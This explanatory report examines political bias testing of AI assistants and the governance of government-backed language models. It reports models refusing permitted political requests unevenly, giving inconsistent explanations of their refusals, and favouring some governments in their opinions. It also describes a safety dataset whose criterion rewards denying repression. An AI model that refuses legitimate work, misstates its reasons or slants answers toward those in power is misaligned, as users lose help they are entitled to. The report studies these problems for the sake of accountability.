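OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That would help with a question such as "Why did the minister steal the flood money?" when the auditors found no theft. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, and changed some default behaviour. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* outlines that revision without mentioning politics.

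Anthropic has similar rules for its model Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral words where it can, and present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". Claude should also be able to describe each side's view in terms that side's supporters would accept. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) adds that none of this permits false balance when the evidence is clear.

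Anthropic applies the rules by writing them into the system prompt of its own Claude app and by rewarding Claude during post-training for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Business customers do not have to follow Anthropic's political standards, so a government customer could set its own, as it could with OpenAI.

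The BBC's Editorial Guidelines resemble these rules in substance. The Guidelines do not require neutrality on every issue, or detachment from basic democratic principles such as the right to vote. But a BBC editor cannot drop impartiality for a customer who wants more favourable coverage.

Broadcasters also put more emphasis on sources. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sets out four requirements for an assistant's answers about news. An answer should be accurate, give the necessary context, separate opinion from fact, and cite sources for its key claims. The citations let users check an answer that no editor has reviewed.

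### The developers' own tests

Anthropic measures political bias with a paired-prompt test. It might ask a model to argue for the Republican health policy and then, separately, for the Democratic one. The 2025 version had 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, in forms that included essays, stories and jokes. Another AI model graded the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. Three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
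- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- Refusals are answers in which the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97 per cent), followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Acknowledging the other side was much less common, and even Opus 4.1, which did so most often, did it in only 46 per cent of answers. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9 per cent. These scores date from November 2025, and most of the companies have since released newer models.

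Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every model's answers, including its own, which is the test's obvious weakness. Anthropic checked the grades by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that the grades are right.

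The graders also disagreed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Such answers would suit a government that wanted to keep people from learning about a subject.

The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably affect the results. A government that buys Claude and writes its own system prompt should therefore not assume that Claude will still score 94 or 95 per cent.

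OpenAI built a different test, which it describes in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, on five axes:

| Axis | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
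| User escalation | Repeating and strengthening the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate view and leaving out others when nobody asked for one side |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Neutral questions drew little bias, but charged questions drew more, especially liberal ones. The bias most often took the form of personal opinions, lopsided coverage or escalation.

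OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If, hypothetically, one answer in a hundred were about politics, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1 per cent of political answers.

Both companies focused on American politics, and both set the standard and ran the test themselves. OpenAI also excluded web search from its test, so it would not detect an assistant that retrieved only the ministry's press releases.

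Human judges are an alternative. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Because members of both parties saw the slant, the result is harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But the study measures how answers look to readers, and readers who dislike the facts can see an accurate answer as slanted.

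### The broadcasters' test

In June and July 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions to all four assistants, and some added questions about local affairs. Human graders found that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers.

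Some of the errors would be serious in a state-linked assistant. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and answered that, according to the site, he had not. An assistant that searched only government sites could make the same mistake about the flood-relief contracts, reporting that official sources show no wrongdoing when the ministry had never published the audit. The toolkit also lists omitted viewpoints, an overconfident tone and refusals to answer legitimate news questions as separate kinds of failure.

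The broadcasters' 45 per cent and OpenAI's 0.01 per cent measure different things, so they do not conflict. OpenAI looked for political slant across everything people ask ChatGPT, while the broadcasters looked for any serious fault in answers about news, including a link that did not support the claim beside it. The broadcasters' figure is therefore not a rate of political bias, and without matched questions about rival parties it cannot show whether an assistant favours one of them.

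The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because AI companies use their articles and compete for their audiences. The graders knew which assistant they were judging. But the broadcasters' examples include the question and the error, so readers can check many of them. The four assistants have changed considerably since 2025, so the percentages may not describe the current versions.

### Criticising leaders at home and abroad

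A model can treat American parties evenly and still protect some foreign rulers. In the Oversight Board's 2026 test, models refused to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as freer ones. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4. It had scored 94 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's measure and refused 3 per cent of Anthropic's prompts. Osmonbekov also contrasts that score with the Board's findings.

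The Board asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. Refusal rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
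| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast both treated the two groups about equally, but Grok would have been far more helpful to a user who wanted a protest flyer. An auditor should therefore report the overall refusal rate as well as the gap between the groups.

The two tests of Claude differ in more than the choice of leaders. The Board used a short, generic system prompt in place of Anthropic's, and a protest flyer is a more pointed request than an essay. One trait Anthropic has used in training discourages rhetoric that people could use for political ads or propaganda. That may explain Claude's caution about flyers in general, but not why Claude would write one about Donald Trump and not about Xi Jinping.

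An auditor has to compare what a model does in matching cases and disregard its explanations of its rules, which the Board warns are unreliable. When Claude declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, its explanation was that its rule applied to any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote every flyer requested about Trump.

The result for Taiwan complicates the Board's explanation that models reflect restrictive speech laws. People there can criticise their leaders freely, yet the refusal rate for Taiwan was the fifth-highest of the ten places tested, above the rate for one of the countries that punish such criticism. Models may refuse requests on subjects that are treated as sensitive in their training text, regardless of local law.

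### Calculating a gap

An auditor of a state-linked assistant would want to compare how it treats its home government with how it treats foreign ones. In an invented example, the auditor sends 100 requests to criticise the home government and 100 similar requests about foreign governments. The assistant refuses 12 of the requests about the home government and 2 of the others, a gap of 10 percentage points.

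Another 200 requests would give slightly different counts, because the model chooses words partly at random and the auditor could have picked other requests. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, which here is about 7 points. It therefore runs from about 3 to 17 points. Zero lies outside it, so the auditor has good evidence that the assistant protects the home government, but poor evidence of how strongly. With 1,000 requests of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between about 8 and 12 points. (The formula is only approximate when one group has as few as two refusals.)

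This calculation assumes that the samples are independent. If the auditor had written only 20 different requests about each side and sent each one five times, the repeats would add much less information than new requests would. If each request nearly always got the same response, the interval would run from roughly −5 to 25 points, and the apparent bias could be due to chance.

Matching the requests can help. Suppose the auditor used the same 100 requests for both governments, changing only the name, and the assistant refused two in both versions and 10 more only for the home government. The interval for the difference would then be about 4 to 16 points.

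The Board faced the same problem on a larger scale. It collected 13,524 responses to all its prompts, but it repeated each prompt five times and covered only ten places. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of refusing to write critical material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 to 27. The direction of the difference is clear, but its size is very uncertain. Testing more countries would have reduced that uncertainty much more than repeating the same prompts.

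### What refusal rates miss

An assistant can answer every question and still take the government's side. The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether leaders had done a good job, whether to support them and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. DeepSeek-V3 gave a clear answer to all 60 of these questions about China, so a test that counted only refusals would have given it a perfect score, but it favoured the authorities every time.

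Together, the ten models refused to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for both groups of countries, but the content of their answers differed. They were more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow criticism, and also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against governments that punish it. Some of the second result may reflect concern for the user rather than deference to repressive governments. Risk appeared in the model's reasoning for 57 per cent of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such answers about freer places. A score that counts all these answers as favourable to the government would therefore count some warnings about arrest as praise.

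Tone is harder to measure. The Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, which catches the most obvious evasions, but a weak flyer with one mild complaint would pass. OpenAI's axes cover the model's tone towards the user more than its tone towards the politician. An answer could include every relevant fact and still favour the minister by describing the minister's "swift response" and the opposition's "demands".

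Detecting an omission requires knowing what the answer should have contained. A general-purpose grading model may have no information about the 14 contracts, and could give full marks to a fluent answer that left them out. The auditor would have to list the essential facts beforehand and check each answer against them. This takes local knowledge and has to be redone as events change, which is probably one reason developers test long-running issues such as immigration and taxes more than recent scandals.

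The language of the question and the user's location can also change the answer. Chinese models, for instance, are more likely to evade a political request without openly refusing when the prompt is in Chinese. An operator could also apply its restrictions only to users inside the country, so that foreign testers never saw them. The Board asked everything in English, from Australia, and turned off the cloud companies' optional safety filters, which was sensible for studying the underlying models. But a citizen who uses a state-linked assistant at home would write in the national language and get whatever filters the operator had installed.

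Most of these tests use a single question and answer. A user who keeps pressing, or who has told the assistant which party they support, may get a quite different answer. The broadcasters' toolkit lists excessive sensitivity to a question's wording, including telling users what they want to hear, as a separate fault.

### The objection that nobody is neutral

Some critics reject all such rules and tests because no neutral standpoint exists from which to judge political answers. Whoever designs a test must decide which topics to include, which views are significant and which words are loaded. Calling the flood-relief affair either a "scandal" or an "administrative irregularity" takes a side. Balancing the two main American parties treats the midpoint between them as the centre, although it might be far from the centre in Sweden or Iran.

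The published rules include moral commitments that many people would support. OpenAI wants its models to condemn slavery and genocide without presenting two sides, and the Oversight Board judges models by international human rights law. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that different measures might give quite different results.

Even so, an auditor can test for equal treatment without deciding where the political centre is. If an assistant writes a protest flyer about a foreign president but refuses the same request about its own country's president, it has applied a double standard, whatever the auditor's politics. Accuracy is testable too, because the minister's supporters and opponents can both check whether the audit counted 14 contracts.

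This reply still requires judgement, because someone must decide which requests match and governments do not all behave alike. If the home government broke its procurement law and a foreign government did not, an accurate assistant should criticise the home government more. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by inventing a scandal and changing only the country's name, as researchers have done with requests for help with petitions and protests. For real events, testers need the list of facts.

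An assistant could also pass a test of equal treatment by being equally unhelpful or equally wrong about everyone, so both kinds of test are needed. Neither can settle whether the minister should resign, but the assistant can set out the arguments and leave the decision to the citizen. The objection is a good reason for a developer not to present even that answer as free of any viewpoint.

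## How national language models are governed now

The tests of political answers described so far covered commercial models, including all ten in the Oversight Board's study. Switzerland, Singapore, the Netherlands, Spain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have backed their own language models, and outsiders know much less about those models' answers about the governments that backed them. Other governments buy a commercial assistant or ask its developer for a local version.

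### Switzerland's Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). Other organisations build products on Apertus. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

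The Swiss state supports Apertus largely with computing time. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports grants of ten million processor hours a year on Alps, a public supercomputer, partly to protect the country's "digital sovereignty". Three academics lead the project. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, appoints the presidents of the two universities behind Apertus, but the constitution guarantees academic freedom, which the researchers could cite if a minister ordered a change to the model. No court has decided whether that guarantee covers a chatbot's answers.

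Apertus's developers publish the model's weights (its internal numbers), intermediate versions, training code and the scripts that rebuild its training data. The data contains 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). A researcher could count how often ministries' press releases appear in it, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media in an open dataset. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, lists both the pretraining and post-training data as released and documented.

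The developers also excluded every website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling, and removed older copies of those sites' pages. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, says in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that this removed 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest. The policy respects authors, but it could skew the political content, because newspapers have more reason than ministries to keep AI companies out. The developers have published lists of the excluded sites, so researchers could measure the effect.

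### The Apertus charter

For controversial subjects, the developers trained Apertus to follow the Swiss AI Charter, which has eleven articles and is about two pages long. They renamed it the Apertus Charter with version 1.5, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Several clauses would help the citizen who asks about the flood-relief contracts. Under these clauses, Apertus should cite evidence, separate verified facts from opinion, and present information neutrally "without manipulation or distortion of democratic debate".

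Other clauses are more political than they look. The charter favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". These preferences fit Swiss politics, but they could count against a party that wants sudden change. Under the charter, the model should also correct dangerous misinformation, particularly when it threatens safety or "public trust", and a minister could describe an unwelcome corruption story as that kind of misinformation. No clause covers instructions from a government, and Article 10 keeps "ultimate control" with humans without specifying which ones.

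To apply the charter, the developers first had another AI model go through a large collection of prompts and label as controversial those whose answer depended on a person's ideology. They then added prompts from two other datasets to the controversial group, bringing it to 72,698. In a check of 800 prompts labelled by human volunteers, the model's labels matched 73 per cent of the time, and the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent. A question about the contracts could therefore easily have landed in the other group, where an ordinary scoring model judged the answers without the charter.

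Five open-weight models then wrote answers to the controversial prompts, and Apertus wrote ten of its own for each. A judge, the AI model Qwen3-32B, received the full charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The developers turned the ratings into a rank:

reward = (number of Apertus's ten answers that scored no higher) ÷ 10

An answer that scored at least as well as eight of the ten would get 0.8. Training made highly ranked answers more likely, with a penalty that kept the model close to its earlier version.

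The judge, Qwen3-32B, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, as do three of the five models that wrote answers. Qwen models have avoided subjects that are sensitive in China, so the judge could have rewarded an evasive answer about Tiananmen even though it was meant to apply Swiss values. There is no evidence that this happened, and anyone can check by comparing the published versions of Apertus from before and after this step. Schlag's 2026 account describes a variety of open-weight models as judges, which would reduce any one company's influence. He also says the training uses no direct human feedback.

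The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Among those with an opinion, an average of 97.3 per cent agreed that chatbots should follow each article. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6 per cent, for the article on the limits of professional advice. The sample was small, and it is hard to object to clear, accurate and useful answers. The survey would have revealed more if it had asked what Apertus should do when two articles conflict, or when an official dislikes an accurate answer.

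Hernández-Cano and colleagues also published a recommended system prompt, which summarises the charter. Organisations that run Apertus don't have to use the prompt. The licence lets a ministry download the model, write its own instructions and keep them secret.

### Tests of Apertus

Outsiders have tested several aspects of Apertus, but no published test compares its answers about the Swiss government with its answers about other governments. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* found stereotypes in the model's answers. When asked to imagine a cleaner with three children who loved to cook, the model described a Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. Swissinfo is part of the Swiss public broadcaster, so one publicly funded institution was checking another.

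The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, its tool for answering residents' questions about the city. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that version 1.5 declined to answer more readily when it lacked information, but was still worse than commercial models at limiting every statement to what the sources supported. That weakness would matter in an answer about an audit. One answer about Zurich's population was wrong partly because the search system had picked an outdated source.

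In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models, none of them Swiss, the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums in the four national languages and asked them to vote. The government makes a recommendation on each referendum, so this is a good test of how often a model sides with the government. The models did so in 48 to 89 per cent of votes. DeepSeek agreed most, but it agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte almost exactly as often, which Barmettler takes as a sign of centrism rather than deference. The language strongly affected how some models voted. Mistral gave the same answer in all four languages only half the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-5.4.

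### Singapore, the Netherlands and Spain

AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION with money from the National Research Foundation, which is part of the Prime Minister's Office. It adapts existing models to Southeast Asian languages and has built versions on Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and, more recently, Apertus. AI Singapore's Leslie Teo told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Schlag lists SEA-LION as fully open, but that can be true only of versions built on an open model, because publishing everything AI Singapore added to Qwen would not reveal the data Alibaba trained it on.

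Under a 2019 law on online falsehoods, a minister in Singapore can also order the publisher of a statement to post a correction, a power the Swiss government lacks. The publisher can appeal to a court only afterwards. It is unclear how the law would apply to an assistant's private answers.

Three organisations are building the Dutch model, GPT-NL: the research institute TNO, the universities' computing cooperative SURF, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, an agency of the justice ministry. The economics ministry provided €13.5 million in 2023. The team chose to train the model from scratch on text it had permission to use, and in 2025 it agreed with Dutch news publishers to use their archives in return for a share of any income. To protect that arrangement, it planned to license the model rather than let everyone download it. GPT-NL is therefore less open than Apertus, but it may have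 been trained on a larger amount of independent journalism, which could matter more than openness when users ask about the government.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed Spain's ALIA language models. The largest has 40 billion parameters, is free to download and covers Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and other European languages. The Spanish government owns 60 per cent of the centre, the Catalan government 30 per cent and a university the rest. The two governments have often disagreed, most seriously over Catalan independence, so each has some reason to watch for signs that the model favours the other. When the Spanish government presented ALIA in January 2025, the first planned uses included a chatbot for the tax agency.

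None of the three projects is known to have published a policy on political answers or to have had those answers independently tested. AI Singapore runs its own benchmark, SEA-HELM, but it mainly covers language skills, culture and toxic content.

### Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and the Emirati models

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority began developing the ALLaM models. The company Humain took them over and launched the app Humain Chat in August 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, according to MENA Tech's *Humain Launches the First Saudi-Built Chatbot with Arabic and English Support*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company. The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025) reported that Humain described the app as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage". Bloomberg raised the possibility that the app would comply with government censorship requests,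 according to Gizmodo, but did not report a test.

Nacar (2025) tested the app in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, giving it 23 prompts five times each. Three commercial AI models scored the answers on categories such as dialect, arithmetic and safety, but not on political accuracy. Nacar judged ALLaM ready for real use.

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored models from 1 to 5 on how appropriate their answers were for Arab culture. On politics and religious sects, a small ALLaM model scored 3.41 for prompts in Arabic, compared with 3.65 for GPT-5 and 3.93 for Gemini 3.1. The ALLaM model's score fell to 2.88 in English and 2.39 in Chinese. These scores measure tact rather than completeness, so an answer about a prince's finances could be rated as appropriate because it left out the important facts.

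In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute, part of an Abu Dhabi government research council, develops Falcon and lets anyone download its weights. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) describes AI decisions in the UAE as concentrated in "a single command chain" under the minister of state for AI and two federal offices. No known published test measures whether Falcon answers political questions accurately.

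More information is available about Jais, a second Emirati family of models. MBZUAI, a state university in Abu Dhabi, develops it with the companies Inception and Cerebras, according to *Jais 2* (2026). *Jais 3* (2026) describes the successor model, whose developers ran a safety test on topics that are sensitive in the Arab world, including claims about governments and leaders. It reports that five models gave safe answers more than 98 per cent of the time in all three settings of the test.

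"Safe" is hard to define, and *Jais 3* acknowledges that its meaning can depend on political perspective. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), an earlier collection of questions on similar subjects, gives criteria for both a government's perspective and its opponents'. One criterion is whether an answer about political repression refutes the claims and confirms "the narrative of the government". Another is whether the answer confirms the opposition's narrative. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to study disagreement, but a model trained to be safe by the first criterion would learn to deny accurate reports of repression, and its safety score would go up.

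### American purchasing rules

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

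In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum on how to apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as details of system prompts, filters and bias tests, but should avoid demanding trade secrets such as the model's weights. Under the order, a supplier that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

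Supporters see the government as an ordinary customer setting terms for a product. They point to real failures, such as the images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers that Google's Gemini produced in 2024. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told the Associated Press that the order was mild because it mainly required companies to disclose deliberate slants. The budget office's emphasis on documents supports his reading.

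Critics object that the government will judge its own suppliers' neutrality. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said officials should not decide what counts as truth for AI. The order's examples all concern ideas associated with the left, and its description of DEI includes concepts that scholars study and dispute, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Companies usually sell much the same model to everyone, so they might also change the public's version to keep the government as a customer.

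The two sides are partly describing different things, the rules as written and their effect on companies. The written rules mostly call for disclosure. Their effect will depend on which answers officials complain about, and a supplier may act before anyone complains. The rules also cover the supplier's conduct in much more detail than the agency's. If an agency told its chatbot to praise the agency, the supplier would not have broken the neutrality principle by delivering a model that follows instructions. VOA's firewall, by contrast, was aimed at officials, though it had weaknesses.

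### Britain's GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service has built GOV.UK Chat, which uses pages on the government's website to answer questions. In a trial that began in November 2024, the service offered the tool to up to 15,000 users of the site's business pages. OpenAI supplied the model, and the service added checks meant to stop the tool from, among other things, taking a political position.

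That restriction makes sense for a tool that explains how to register for tax, but a citizen who asked about the flood-relief contracts would still need the facts, which are hard to provide from the tool's sources. Britain's National Audit Office publishes its reports on its own website, while ministries publish their replies on GOV.UK. A tool that searched only GOV.UK could find the ministry's defence more easily than the criticism, even if nobody intended that. It would then be better for the tool to refuse to answer, if it also told the citizen where to find the audit.

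### ChatGPT for partner governments

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers governments data centres and local versions of ChatGPT, with an initial goal of ten projects. When the programme began in May 2025, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called the extent of customisation one of the big questions. OpenAI answered it nine months later in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026).

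OpenAI says it will not allow its models, wherever they run, to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life. It makes a stricter promise for ChatGPT itself, which is that a local version may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires an omission, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, though not the information itself. It will also identify anything added.

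If a government banned discussion of audits until a minister had replied to them, citizens would learn that ChatGPT had left out audit findings because of that law, and could look for them elsewhere. In 1988, British broadcasters could similarly tell viewers about the ban on Sinn Féin's voices. Few other safeguards for AI assistants are as specific as this kind of disclosure.

However, OpenAI can change the promise, and no outside body enforces it. A ministry that built its own assistant on an OpenAI model would face only the general limits. It is unclear whether a one-sided account of the flood contracts would count as manipulation.

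The first pilot, a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, is unlikely to test any of this, but a version for the UAE might. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a plan to adapt ChatGPT to local dialect and Emirati law through post-training. It cites a Semafor report in which a person involved said a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". That goal would be hard to reconcile with leaving the balance of facts alone. However, the claim rests on one unnamed person, and OpenAI also planned to keep its standard ChatGPT available in the country. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions would show whether the facts had changed.

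### Control over releases

A government can put pressure on an AI company without mentioning how the company's models answer political questions. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

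Nothing suggests that officials used these powers to change what a model says about the president. But a company that needs their goodwill for its next release has a reason to avoid annoying them, and a ban on editorial instructions would not remove that reason. Foreign governments also worry that Washington could interrupt an assistant that depends on an American company's servers. A downloaded model would at least keep working if that happened. Schlag makes a related case for Apertus, arguing that a model's trainer decides its values and what it refuses to answer, while its operator sees every question.

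### Common and rare protections

The six national projects differ more in who runs them than in who pays for them.

| Project | Developer or owner | Main funder | Who chooses the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Swiss federal government, largely in computing time | The universities, whose presidents the government appoints |
| SEA-LION | AI Singapore, at a public university | National Research Foundation | No published rule known |
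| GPT-NL | TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute | Dutch economics ministry | The three partners |
| ALIA | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spanish government | The centre's council, on which both owner governments sit |
| ALLaM and Humain Chat | Humain | Saudi Public Investment Fund | The fund; the crown prince chairs both |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | The government, through its research council |

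They have published much less about political answers than about their technology.

| Project | Weights | Training data | Policy on political answers | Outside test of political answers | Route for complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Open | Open | Charter, silent on government instructions | None known | Privacy and copyright requests |
| SEA-LION | Open | Depends on the base model | None known | None known | None known for political answers |
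| GPT-NL | Under licence | Partly open | None known | None known | None known for political answers |
| ALIA | Open | Partly open | None known | None known | None known for political answers |
| ALLaM and Humain Chat | Small model open, app closed | Closed | None known | Cultural appropriateness only | None known for political answers |
| Falcon | Open | Partly open | None known | None known | None known for political answers |

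Open weights are common among the six projects, and several of the projects are based in universities or research centres with some independence from ministers. Few publish a charter or enough about their training data for outsiders to rebuild it. None is known to have its own editorial firewall or an outside body that hears complaints about political answers.

Releasing a model openly is weak evidence that it is independent of government. Anyone can download Falcon, although the Abu Dhabi government controls the institute that makes it. Open weights let outsiders test a model, but most citizens will use it through an app whose instructions, sources and filters can stay secret. The release of all of Apertus's data also does not show whether an official ever asked for something to be left out.

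Public information is scarcest on government requests for changes that affect a model's answers. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose how they respond to these requests at every stage, from training to daily use. None of the national projects is known to publish this information. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a government never interferes or makes its requests in private.

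## Arrangements for an independent national assistant, and how to check them

Governments have mostly built national language models as technology projects, and few have published rules on what ministers may ask of them. Two proposals instead use the public broadcaster as a starting point. Neither deals directly with ministers' requests, but the history of public broadcasting suggests what to add. AI companies have also recently let outside evaluators into their offices, on terms that the operator of a national assistant could adapt.

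### The British AI Corporation and CanGPT

*Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a 2024 collection by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes a British AI Corporation modelled roughly on the BBC. A charter would commit the corporation to building AI systems that strengthen "fairness, honesty and creativity". The government would give it preferential access to public computers and about £250 million at the start, which Chatham House thinks would pay for hundreds of experts for several years. After that, most of its income would come from people using its products, much as the early BBC took a share of the income from every radio set sold.

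The nearest thing to a rule on political answers is that the corporation should amplify truth and not misinformation. Chatham House does not explain who would decide what is true when a minister disputes an audit, who would appoint the board, or what officials could ask the staff to change. Two of the financial details would also give the government power over the corporation. Its access to public computers would depend on complying with its mission, so whoever judged compliance could cut off that access. It would also compete for government contracts, which could make ministries some of its largest customers.

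In *Could a national, public ‘CanGPT’ be Canada’s answer to ChatGPT?*, McKelvey (2025) suggests that Canada's Parliament sponsor a public model and expand the mandate of an organisation like CBC/Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, to provide it. The model could be trained on the broadcaster's archive, government datasets and public domain material. Canadians could use it online or run it on their own machines.

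A broadcaster's archive should be a better source for political answers than ministries' press releases, because much of it is the work of journalists who questioned ministers. But it is small compared with the text used to train a model. Forty years of NHK's broadcasts come to about 20 million sentences, or 600 million tokens at 30 tokens a sentence. That is 0.004 per cent of the text in Apertus's training data. The Walrus' *Forget ChatGPT—Canada Can Cook Up Its Own AI* suggested that the CBC's back catalogue would provide enough data. Even if that catalogue were a hundred times larger than NHK's, CanGPT would need a great deal of other text, or a finished model from somebody else.

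McKelvey leaves open how to fund the model and keep it up to date, but wants Canadians to debate its limits through democratic institutions instead of leaving them to technology companies. That makes sense for a rule about deepfake pornography but is riskier for answers about the government, because the governing party usually has the most votes in the institution that would set the limits. The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for public investment in AI, also wants the public to have "ultimate control". Somebody has to exercise that control on the public's behalf, and ministers will say that voters elected them to do it.

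### A charter that defines interference

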